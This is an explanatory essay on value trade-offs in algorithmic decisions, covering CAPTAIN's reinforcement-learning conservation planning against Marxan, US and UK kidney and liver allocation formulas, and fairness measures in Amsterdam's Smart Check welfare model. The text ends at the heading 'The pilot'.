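Marxan normally makes a plan in one step, based on where species live at a single point in time. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial Intelligence), a program that can plan over time as species move and threats change. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation* (Silvestro, 2024) compares the process to a video game in which the player places protected areas and scores points for each species that survives.

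The game simulates a landscape divided into cells, which can hold thousands of species and millions of individual plants or animals. At each step some individuals die, others replace them, and offspring spread to nearby cells. Growing human disturbance reduces the number of individuals a cell can support and kills sensitive species faster. The climate also changes. Each game starts with different species and different patterns of disturbance.

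The agent receives a summary of each block of cells it could protect, including the number of species that no protected block yet contains, the number of rare species, and the block's cost relative to the money left. The agent isn't given each species' sensitivity to disturbance, but it can learn something about this from changes in the species' numbers.

A neural network turns these summaries into a probability of protecting each block. In most of the experiments, the agent could protect one block per step if it had the money. Protecting a block reduces disturbance there to a low level and keeps it low, but does nothing about climate change. In one game, the ten protected blocks contained 447 species, but only 421 were alive at the end because the climate had changed.

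The researchers define the reward. If they give every species the same value, the agent earns the most reward by preventing as many extinctions as possible. They can also value species by price or by evolutionary distinctiveness, or ignore species and reward the agent for the area it protects.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ. The computer makes several copies of the network, adds a small random change ε to the parameters of each, and plays a full game with every copy. If copy *p* earns a reward *R*ₚ and the recent average is *R̄*, the update is

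θ ← θ + 0.1 × average of (*R*ₚ − *R̄*)εₚ

The computer shifts the parameters toward the changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. It repeats this until the network stops improving.

### Species, money or area

Silvestro and colleagues compared each trained policy with one that picked blocks at random, averaging the results over 250 simulations.

| What the reward counts | Average result compared with random choice |
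|---|---|
| All species equally | 26% more species protected |
| Species by commercial value, such as timber price | 10.9% lower species losses |
| Area protected | 27.6% more area, but 13.6% higher species losses |

The policy that maximised area bought the cheapest cells, regardless of which species lived there. Results for species varied so much between simulations that neither the money reward nor the area reward differed significantly from random choice. These results don't show that rewarding area harms species, but it didn't reliably help them, which matters because nearly 200 countries have pledged to protect 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030. A government can meet an area target by protecting places that nobody wanted to farm, fish or mine anyway. The reef's 20 per cent rule made that strategy harder because it applied to each bioregion separately, so a large closure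 in one could not make up for a small one in another.

Having recent data mattered more than having high-quality data. The agent protected 26 per cent more species than random choice when it had full surveys at every step, 24.9 per cent more when it had error-prone records at every step, like those volunteers collect, and 20 per cent more when it had one perfect survey at the start.

### CAPTAIN against Marxan

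Silvestro and colleagues compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, which they modified to keep within a fixed budget. When both programs selected all their sites at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64 per cent of simulations, with an average improvement of 9.2 per cent in preventing species loss. When the programs added one site per step and CAPTAIN had full survey data throughout, it did better in 77.2 per cent of simulations and reduced species losses by 18.5 per cent on average.

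CAPTAIN had some advantages in this test. It was trained in the same kind of simulated world, and the test measured what it was trained to reduce, whereas Marxan is usually used to meet targets at low cost.

A test with data from Madagascar was closer to Marxan's usual use. The map had 22,394 squares, each five kilometres across, and showed the likely ranges of 1,517 tree species found only on the island. The budget covered at most 10 per cent of the squares, and the aim was to protect at least 10 per cent of every species' range. The researchers made 50 versions of the data to allow for uncertainty about where species had survived human pressure. CAPTAIN met the target for all species in 68 per cent of these versions, and Marxan did so in no more than 2 per cent.

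That gap looks very large partly because missing the target for a single tree species counts as failure. CAPTAIN still did clearly better on the median share of a species' range under protection, with 22 per cent against Marxan's 14 per cent. The result is more impressive because CAPTAIN had trained only on invented landscapes. Neither program guarantees the best possible plan, and the comparison doesn't show how far either was from it.

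### What a cost map leaves out

The Madagascar test also needed a cost for each square, and the researchers made it proportional to human disturbance. Disturbance may be a reasonable guide to how hard a place is to protect, but it is a poor guide to what local people would lose. A family that gathers honey in an intact forest leaves little trace, so their forest gets a low cost, while a heavily logged forest nearby gets a high one. If planners took these costs at face value, the cost term would give the least protection to the people who had done the least damage.

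Critics of conservation mapping have historical grounds for concern. Governments created some early reserves by forcing people off the land, and these "conservation refugees" had good reason to resent conservation. In 2021 the researchers Wyborn and Evans called on conservation to "break free from global priority mapping" because global maps erase "local context and difference". *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (2023), written by the participants in a Harvard workshop, warns that AI can unintentionally reinforce existing power structures.

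Livelihoods are the easiest of people's potential losses to put on a cost map, because planners can estimate lost income. But a single number for each square doesn't show who bears the loss. One area may support hunter-gatherers, fishers and informal miners, and a plan with a low total cost can still ruin one of these groups.

Rights are harder to represent this way. Suppose that people live on site A in the example with a budget of 6. Neither calculation included them, and the one that counted every species equally selected their home. The planners could protect them by raising the cost of A from 4 to 7, but this would work only while the agency couldn't afford A. With a budget of 6, the agency would choose B and C. If a donor raised the budget to 9, the agency could afford A and C, which would again hold the most species.

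If the residents have a right to stay, the planners should treat it as a condition and exclude A unless the residents consent. Marxan lets users lock a site out of every plan. A site can also be protected without removing its residents. The reef's zoning plan expressly provided for traditional hunting and other customary uses by Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders, and GBRMPA said the plan was not intended to extinguish native title. Those protections were in the law and the zoning rules, so they did not depend on a cost estimate.

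Attachment to land raises the problem of incommensurable values. Marxan Solutions suggests that planners can enter spiritual sites as features with targets of their own. But the program treats every occurrence of a feature as equally valuable. Given a target of 30 per cent of burial grounds, it could protect one community's and leave out another's. A target of 100 per cent would prevent this, but it would also put every burial ground inside a reserve, which helps only if the reserve's rules let people keep visiting.

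### The planners' reply

Planners don't generally claim that a map can capture all this. Silvestro says that the cultural value of land and the fair distribution of resources are for people, not software, to consider. The reef case supports this defence, because Marxan produced a draft for the authority, and the public had two formal chances to object before Parliament saw the plan. The defence is weaker where a government has no such process and treats the computer's map as the plan.

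Silvestro, Goria and colleagues also argue, in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, that local decisions are not enough. Separate local projects can miss globally endangered species or fail to connect habitats. They may also favour accessible places over those with the most threatened wildlife, and may lack the money to compete with damaging industries. This is a good argument for drawing regional maps, but it does not entitle planners to override the people who live in the mapped areas. An agency can use a map to decide where to start talks and still need residents' consent before it acts.

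Silvestro and colleagues want to bring local and Indigenous communities into the training itself. CAPTAIN would first produce a plan from the biological and cost data. Communities would respond to it, the program would train again with their responses in the reward, and the cycle would repeat until the plan was satisfactory. The new reward would be roughly

*R* = *R*(nature and cost) + α × *R*(people)

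where α sets the weight of local preferences. Planners could show people two plans at a time and ask which they prefer. A standard statistical model would then give each plan a score, so that a one-point lead means about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. People could also mark places such as hunting grounds or sacred sites on a map, or describe their concerns in words for a language model to convert into numbers.

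Communities disagree among themselves, and their most vocal or digitally skilled members could dominate the feedback. An earlier version, in *Reconciling top-down conservation priorities with bottom-up local needs* by Silvestro, Goria and Antonelli, did not address these conflicts. The later version proposes training CAPTAIN to do as well as possible for whichever group the plan serves worst. This rule has a long history in theories of how to combine preferences, but someone would still have to decide which groups to recognise.

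Before consulting anyone, the researchers would have language models play local officials and residents to check that the software can handle contradictory feedback. They insist that this is only an engineering test, partly because the models' training data contain so little Indigenous knowledge.

The proposal had not been tried in the field by 2026. Silvestro and colleagues describe workshops and surveys that a real trial should include, but they report no results from such a trial and say that CAPTAIN still lacks an effective way to take account of local needs. Researchers have meanwhile used the existing program in studies of ecological restoration (2025) and agricultural biodiversity (2026).

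Even if the method works as intended, the result will depend heavily on α. Suppose the residents of A give a score of −1 to any plan that includes their home and 0 to every other plan. When every species counts once, the plan with A and C scores 4 − α and the plan with B and C scores 3, so CAPTAIN leaves A out if α is above 1. If biologists then find another 20 species on A, α has to be above 21 for A to be left out, even though the residents object no less strongly than before.

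## Kidney transplants: who receives the next organ

A donated kidney can go to only one person, and in July 2012, 92,696 people were on the US waiting list for one. Dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, can keep people alive without a transplant, but about a fifth of patients die within a year of starting it. David Robinson gives that figure in the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, which covers *Voices in the Code*, his history of the US kidney formula.

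A hospital could give the next kidney to the patient who would live longest with it, the one most likely to die soon without it, or the one who has waited longest. It could also favour a patient who may not get another chance because their antibodies attack most donated kidneys. Pregnancy, blood transfusions and earlier transplants can produce these antibodies. In 2010, patients without them received about 17 compatible offers a year, while the hardest to match received 0.09, or one every eleven years. These figures come from the 2012 *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the US allocation rules under federal supervision.

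Few people reject any of these aims, but they disagree about how much weight each should get. OPTN weighted them differently for different organs. In 2012 it ranked liver patients by their risk of dying on the list, lung patients by that risk and their chance of surviving the first year after a transplant, and kidney patients mainly by how long they had waited.

Deciding case by case instead of by formula also has problems. In the early 1960s a Seattle doctor had four dialysis machines and far more patients than he could treat. A committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, read anonymous files and chose who would live. The committee had no clear rules, and it shut down after a public outcry over reports that it favoured men who supported families.

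### Ranking by years of life gained

OPTN began to review its kidney rule in 2003. The rule gave priority mainly to patients who had waited longest, so kidneys that could last for decades often went to people with few years to live. Some young patients got kidneys that soon wore out, so they needed another transplant.

The first proposal was to rank patients by "life years from transplant" (LYFT), which is a patient's predicted lifespan with a particular kidney minus their predicted lifespan on dialysis. If a 30-year-old would live 15 more years on dialysis and 35 with the kidney, her LYFT is 20. A 65-year-old who would live five more years on dialysis and ten with the kidney has a LYFT of 5. He would always rank below her, even though he would also benefit a great deal from the transplant. Stedman, Ahearn and colleagues (2025) put the average gain for older US candidates at about five years.

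Robinson says the idea was popular with doctors who thought that a year of life should count the same whoever lives it. OPTN (2008) asked for comments on a score that combined LYFT with time on dialysis and the quality of the kidney. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons was doubtful. In *Moving kidney allocation forward*, which gave the society's view, Freeman, Matas and colleagues reported no clear agreement on using LYFT.

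The main objection was about age. In simulations, the version that saved the most years of life gave only 10 per cent of transplants to people over 50, who made up 63 per cent of the waiting list. Another objection was about race. Kidney failure is three or four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, partly because of poorer access to medical care, and Robinson argues that a rule that maximises benefit punishes people for care they never had. Hospitals also complained that a patient's rank could change sharply from one kidney to the next, so staff could not tell whose medical tests they needed to keep up to date.

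OPTN then considered giving priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. It dropped the idea in 2011 after hearing that such a rule might breach the Age Discrimination Act. Another plan sorted both patients and kidneys into five bands, but it produced very different waiting times across the bands. The committee ran more than 50 simulations in all.

### The rule that took effect in 2014

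The final design reserved longevity matching for the best kidneys. OPTN scores each kidney using facts about the donor, such as age and cause of death. The top 20 per cent of kidneys go first to the 20 per cent of adults predicted by a formula to live longest after a transplant, although children and the hardest-to-match patients come ahead of them. Expected survival does not affect who receives the other 80 per cent.

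For a patient over 25 without diabetes, the survival formula is

score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if the patient has had a transplant + 0.130 if the patient is not yet on dialysis

Lower scores are better. A 50-year-old who has not started dialysis or had a transplant scores 0.047 × 25 + 0.130 = 1.305, which was just good enough for the top fifth. A 60-year-old scores at least 1.645, however healthy. Nobody in the top fifth was over 54, so for older patients the formula had much the same effect on access to the best kidneys as an explicit age limit. The committee stressed that factors other than age matter a lot, and a 25-year-old with diabetes can miss the top fifth.

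The formula is also a fairly weak predictor. Given two patients, it correctly identifies the one who will live longer about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. OPTN replied that it used the score only to divide patients into two broad groups. This is a reasonable defence of using the score for patients at either extreme, but less so for those close to the cut-off.

Within each group, patients get one point for each year of waiting, which now includes time on dialysis before they joined the list. Previous living donors get four points, the equivalent of four years of waiting. The hardest-to-match patients get 202 points. They also get the first offer of kidneys from anywhere in the country, because points don't help a patient who has no compatible donor nearby.

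The proposal drew 225 responses through OPTN's website, 121 in favour and 96 against. According to OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013), 43 of the opponents were worried about older patients. Another concern was polycystic kidney disease, which usually causes kidney failure after 50 in people who are otherwise fairly healthy, but the committee declined to add it to the formula. The committee called the proposal a fair compromise because people over 50 would receive 52 per cent of transplants, although the proposal offered only about a quarter of the life-years available under the most aggressive version.

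OPTN approved the policy in 2013, and it took effect in December 2014, eleven years after the review began. The early public forums changed the basic design, but the written comments at the end changed little beyond a rule about patient consent. OPTN expected the new rule to add 8,380 years of life annually. At that rate, adopting it five years earlier would have added about 42,000. This estimate is rough, because without the forums OPTN might have adopted LYFT, or nothing. The projection may also have been optimistic. In a simulation described by Smith (2016), the median transplanted kidney lasted 9.07 years instead of 8.82.

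Robinson admires the process, which he thinks produced a compromise people could accept, but he warns that a long argument about a formula can draw attention away from the rest of the system. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), a report on a talk he gave, says that waiting times varied up to twentyfold between regions, yet fewer people paid attention to the regional boundaries than to the formula. The formula also didn't help patients whom hospitals had refused to put on the list. Robinson heard one surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world", referring to the survival rates on which regulators judge hospitals.

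### Adding everything into one score

The 2014 rule sorts patients into classes, and everyone in a higher class comes ahead of everyone in a lower one. A patient who just misses the top fifth can therefore lose a kidney to someone who has waited far less. In 2019 the network began moving all organs to "continuous distribution", a method that avoids these hard boundaries, according to OPTN's *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution*. Each patient gets a rating, usually between 0 and 1, on each of several attributes. The computer multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results.

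The kidney version has ten attributes, and in autumn 2021 OPTN invited the public to help weight them. Participants compared attributes in pairs. Suppose someone says that waiting time is three times as important as distance, distance is twice as important as tissue match, and waiting time is four times as important as tissue match. These answers don't quite fit together, since three times two is six. A common solution is to take the geometric mean of each attribute's ratios, including a 1 for the comparison with itself, and then scale the results to add up to 100 per cent:

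| Attribute | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | (1 × 3 × 4)^(1/3) = 2.29 | 62.5% |
| Distance | (1/3 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 0.87 | 23.8% |
| Tissue match | (1/4 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.50 | 13.7% |

Such questions are hard to answer well because the effect of a weight depends on how much patients differ. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) lists four draft sets of weights, all of which give 40 per cent to antibodies and 4 or 5 per cent to waiting time. But nearly two-thirds of patients in 2010 had no antibodies. The 40 per cent makes no difference between two such patients, while a few years of waiting might decide which of them receives the kidney. A participant who ranks antibodies above waiting time may not realise this.

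The public's answers were also only a starting point. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later searched for weights that would best meet goals chosen by the committee, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list. The drafts differ because the committee tried different limits. In draft A2, the median distance kidneys travel could be no higher than under the existing rule, while in D2 it could rise by up to 25 per cent.

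Suppose a kidney becomes available and two patients differ only in waiting time and distance. Ana has waited two years, and her hospital is within 50 nautical miles of the donor's. Ben has waited nine years, and his is 375 nautical miles away. Waiting earns a full rating at ten years, so Ana gets 0.2 and Ben 0.9. On the draft distance scale Ana gets 1 and Ben 0.55. With the weights as percentages, their points are:

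| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A2 (waiting 3.9, distance 7.9) | 0.78 + 7.90 = 8.68 | 3.51 + 4.35 = 7.86 |
| D2 (waiting 5.1, distance 5.9) | 1.02 + 5.90 = 6.92 | 4.59 + 3.25 = 7.84 |

Ana gets the kidney under A2 and Ben gets it under D2. Ben has waited seven years longer than Ana, and her advantage in distance is worth 9.1 years of waiting under A2 but only 5.2 under D2.

One participant quoted in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) said the new system closely resembled LYFT. That overstates the similarity, because the drafts give longevity matching a weight of no more than 6.4 per cent and apply it only to the same top fifths as before. But hospitals could again find it hard to predict a patient's rank.

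### Kidneys on hold, lungs in use

OPTN planned to finish the kidney proposal by the end of 2025. That July, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, halted all new work on continuous distribution because it was worried about organs going to patients out of order and wanted that problem dealt with first. The organisations that recover organs sometimes skip down the ranking, for example when hospitals keep declining a deteriorating kidney. In the minutes published by OPTN (2025), the kidney committee's chair said the project had been shelved for now, and one member argued that it could continue while the problem was being fixed. HRSA's *A Year in Review* describes the pause as lasting until the problem has been corrected. The kidney version still seems to be on hold in late 2026, so the 2014 rule remains in use, with later changes to its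 geographic provisions.

Lungs moved to continuous distribution in March 2023. Simulations by Valapour and colleagues had predicted 36 to 47 per cent fewer deaths on the waiting list, with larger reductions when distance counted for less. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the first studies, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the list. But patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs from fewer donors, did worse than intended, and OPTN had to adjust their points within months. More lungs also went to patients out of ranked order.

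In November 2025 OPTN's board responded with an emergency change, which took effect in May 2026. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that the weight on distance rose from 10 to 15 per cent, and every other weight shrank in proportion. The board wanted to shorten journeys and make the ranking easier to follow.

The change is larger than the new weight alone indicates, because OPTN also replaced the distance scale. Under the old formulas, a patient 400 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points more than a patient 1,000 nautical miles away. Under the new scale, the difference is 9 points. By comparison, a patient with blood type O gets 4.72 points for being harder to match.

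OPTN's lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the points. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups complained that the board had overridden the committee without consulting patients, and cited modelling that predicted more deaths among the hardest-to-match patients. A study reported by RT Magazine found that the new weights also push patients with blood type O further down the list.

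Neeraj Sinha, who works at a transplant institution, was one of the experts who opposed the change, but he partly reversed his view in a comment to OPTN. He argued that giving distance more weight could weaken the incentive to keep patients on the list until they are desperately ill, and might save more years of life in the long run, even if deaths on the list rose at first. He may be right, but OPTN had not shown this before the change took effect. The lung board acted in under six months, compared with the kidney committee's eleven years, by leaving public consultation until after the new weights were in use. Comments ran until July 2026, and the change lapses after a year unless the board adopts it permanently.

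### A judgement inside a blood test

Patients can start accruing waiting time before dialysis if their kidneys filter no more than 20 millilitres of blood a minute. Laboratories estimate this rate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For years the standard equations gave Black patients a higher result than other patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. One widely used equation, from 2009, multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159. If a white patient's result was 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine got 20.9, which was too high to start accruing waiting time.

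The multiplier came from studies in which Black participants had higher creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The researchers who developed it were trying to estimate kidney function accurately. But when OPTN applied a threshold to the estimates, individual Black patients had to wait longer because of an average difference between groups. OPTN's 2012 proposal was intended to improve access for minority patients, but it kept the threshold of 20.

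OPTN banned race-based equations in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find the Black patients affected and restore their lost waiting time. These patients gained a median of 1.7 years, according to a study in JAMA Internal Medicine that the American Kidney Fund welcomed in *New Study Confirms Progress Made in Transplant Equity by Removing Race* (2026). Their transplant rates also rose, but the correction could not help people who had not been referred for a transplant. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* reports that other groups did not receive fewer transplants, but that getting onto the list remains a problem.

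Race also affected the score for donated kidneys. In the 2012 version, having a Black donor raised a kidney's estimated risk of failure by about 20 per cent, more than having a donor with diabetes or high blood pressure did. OPTN has since removed race from that score too.

### The UK's liver score

LYFT would have favoured younger patients, but a British score that also measures the benefit of a transplant has been criticised for favouring older ones. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that until 2018 the UK offered donated livers to hospitals by region, and each hospital chose among its patients according to need. Most livers from brain-dead donors now go to a named patient, chosen from a national list by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as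 a patient's expected survival over five years with that liver, minus their expected survival over the same period on the waiting list.

The five-year limit makes a large difference. Here are two invented patients:

| | Years lived in the next five without a transplant | Years lived in the next five with one | Score | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 25 years |
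| Aged 62 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 years |

The older patient gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain more over a lifetime. One argument for this is that the younger patient is less likely to die soon and may get a later offer. But she may also become too ill for a transplant while she waits.

PSC Support (2025), a charity for people with a bile duct disease, responded to a review of the scheme jointly with other patient groups. Their response complained that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. It also criticised the predictions, quoting research which found that the score can favour older patients who are not ill enough to meet the usual standard for joining the list over younger patients with severe disease. A longer time limit would not necessarily fix that, because the model may be wrong about who would die without a transplant.

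The scheme moved livers from younger to older patients, but it also reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list, and death rates became similar across age groups. Those who run it can therefore argue that it corrected a disadvantage older patients had faced. Before launch, they tested the method by simulating offers to patients whose records had not been used to build the models. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022 and has since run more simulations.

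Better estimates could answer the complaint about predictions, but NHS Blood and Transplant would still have to choose how many years to count. If it counted a whole lifetime, the 30-year-old would get the liver, and older patients could make the same objection Americans made to LYFT.

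## Welfare checks in Amsterdam: when definitions of fairness conflict

Amsterdam built a model, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. Unlike the transplant formulas, which rank people who all want an organ, it selected people for something they would rather avoid. The city began designing the model in 2019 and tried it on real applications in 2023. Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the national government wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

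Much of the public evidence comes from a 2025 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters documents and several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and city officials ran them and returned only the totals.

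### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends doubtful applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. The payment may be late while they investigate. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review.

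The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Applicants who receive too much must pay it back. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

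Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a looser category than fraud. It used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnic background. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that learns a separate effect for each input and adds the effects together, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged for investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the flag made sense, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

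The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that staff had used their own judgement in labelling these cases. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam lab that the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud.

### Four measures of one model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures of fairness for the original model. Here a flag is "wrong" if the application did not merit investigation.

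| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flags as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

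The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The city chose the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm people and wanted every group to bear an equal part of that burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

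Honest applicants might have preferred the false positive rate, which measures their own chance of being wrongly flagged. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10 per cent of all applicants in each of two groups, so the burden is equal by the city's measure. If 50 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second have nothing to investigate, an honest applicant's chance of being wrongly flagged is 20 per cent in the first group and 12.5 per cent in the second.

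### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both cannot have the same error rates for both. In the Florida data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

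Let *p* be a group's base rate, in this case the share of applications that merit investigation. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right, and the true positive rate is the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model flags. In a group of *N* people, the number of correct flags is *N* × *p* × true positive rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who did not merit investigation gives

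false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × true positive rate

In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 applicants, 20 per cent of applications in one group and 10 per cent in the other are worth investigating. In both groups, the model flags 60 per cent of these applications, and half of all its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Merit investigation | 200 | 100 |
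| Correct flags | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 60 |
| Do not merit investigation | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 120/800 = 15% | 60/900 = 6.7% |

An honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The false positive share is also unequal, at 12 per cent against 6 per cent.

The city could equalise the false positive rates by flagging another 75 honest people in group B. Only 60 of the 195 flags in that group would then be right, or 31 per cent, against 50 per cent in group A. It could instead flag fewer people in group A. If half of the remaining flags in that group were still right, its true positive rate would have to fall from 60 to about 27 per cent, so the model would miss most of the applications it was built to find.

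*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express probabilities. One requirement is that a score of 0.3 means a 30 per cent chance in every group. Another is that people with the same outcome have the same average score regardless of group. A system can meet both requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The result applies to human judgement as well as algorithms, so Amsterdam could not avoid the conflict by leaving the screening to caseworkers.

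### How much the arithmetic rules out

The theorems rule out perfect equality on every measure when predictions are imperfect and base rates differ, but a better model can still reduce several kinds of unfairness at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorems when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, with any reduction in one kind of bias always increasing another.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put a number on this. They consider scores that are accurate probabilities for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For these scores, two kinds of unfairness add up to a fixed total:

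imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

Imbalance is the weighted average gap between the groups' scores among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the weighted average gap between their actual outcomes among people with the same score. In the example above, group A makes up 66.7 per cent of the people who merit investigation and 47.1 per cent of the rest, a difference in group share of 0.196. If the city gave everyone a score of 0.15, the overall base rate, the mean squared error would be 0.1275 and the total unfairness 0.025. All of it would be miscalibration, because the score would be too low for group A and too high for group B. A model with half the squared error would have half the total unfairness. Adjustments that leave accuracy unchanged only move unfairness from one measure to the other, and Elzayn and Goldin found that many common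 fairness fixes mostly do this. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, so the total can be small even when both gaps are large.

Exact equality may also be an unrealistic standard. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tested five real datasets and found that many models come close to equality on three supposedly incompatible measures if small differences between groups are acceptable. They suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 per cent in false positive rates may be satisfactory, depending on the use. The model in the worked example, with a gap of 8.3 percentage points, would pass if the tolerance were ten points, though honest people in group A might not agree that this is close enough.

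Base rates can also change if people respond to the system. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) describe a procedure that first equalises the error rates and then adjusts the penalties or rewards for each group until the groups behave alike. The conflict between the measures then disappears, but people in different groups may face different consequences for the same decision. In Amsterdam this could mean a heavier penalty for one nationality than for another. The procedure might not work there, because a heavier penalty does little to prevent an honest mistake on a form.

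*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) supports the more pessimistic view and extends the analysis to any finite checklist of fairness criteria. It shows that when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about group membership from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything useful for prediction.

None of this settles whether a system is lawful. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, says that lawyers and data scientists often cannot tell how much the statistical methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

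### Reweighting the training data

The city first tested Smart Check in 2022 on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to be wrong about Dutch nationals and women.

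To correct the model's bias by nationality, the team reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose the files contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 were investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 were. A common method sets the weights so that the rate is 50 per cent in both groups:

| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
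|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
| Non-Western | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions. After reweighting, inputs that happen to indicate nationality are less useful to a model, even if nationality itself is not an input.

Whether the weights correct a bias depends on why the rates differed. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of non-Western applicants, the weights undo some of that bias. If those applicants really had more problems in their paperwork, perhaps because the forms are hard to follow in a second language, the weights keep the model from learning a real difference. Nobody can tell from the old files which explanation is right, because city staff chose whom to investigate and decided what counted as a problem.

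In the city's tests, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. The model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

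### The pilot

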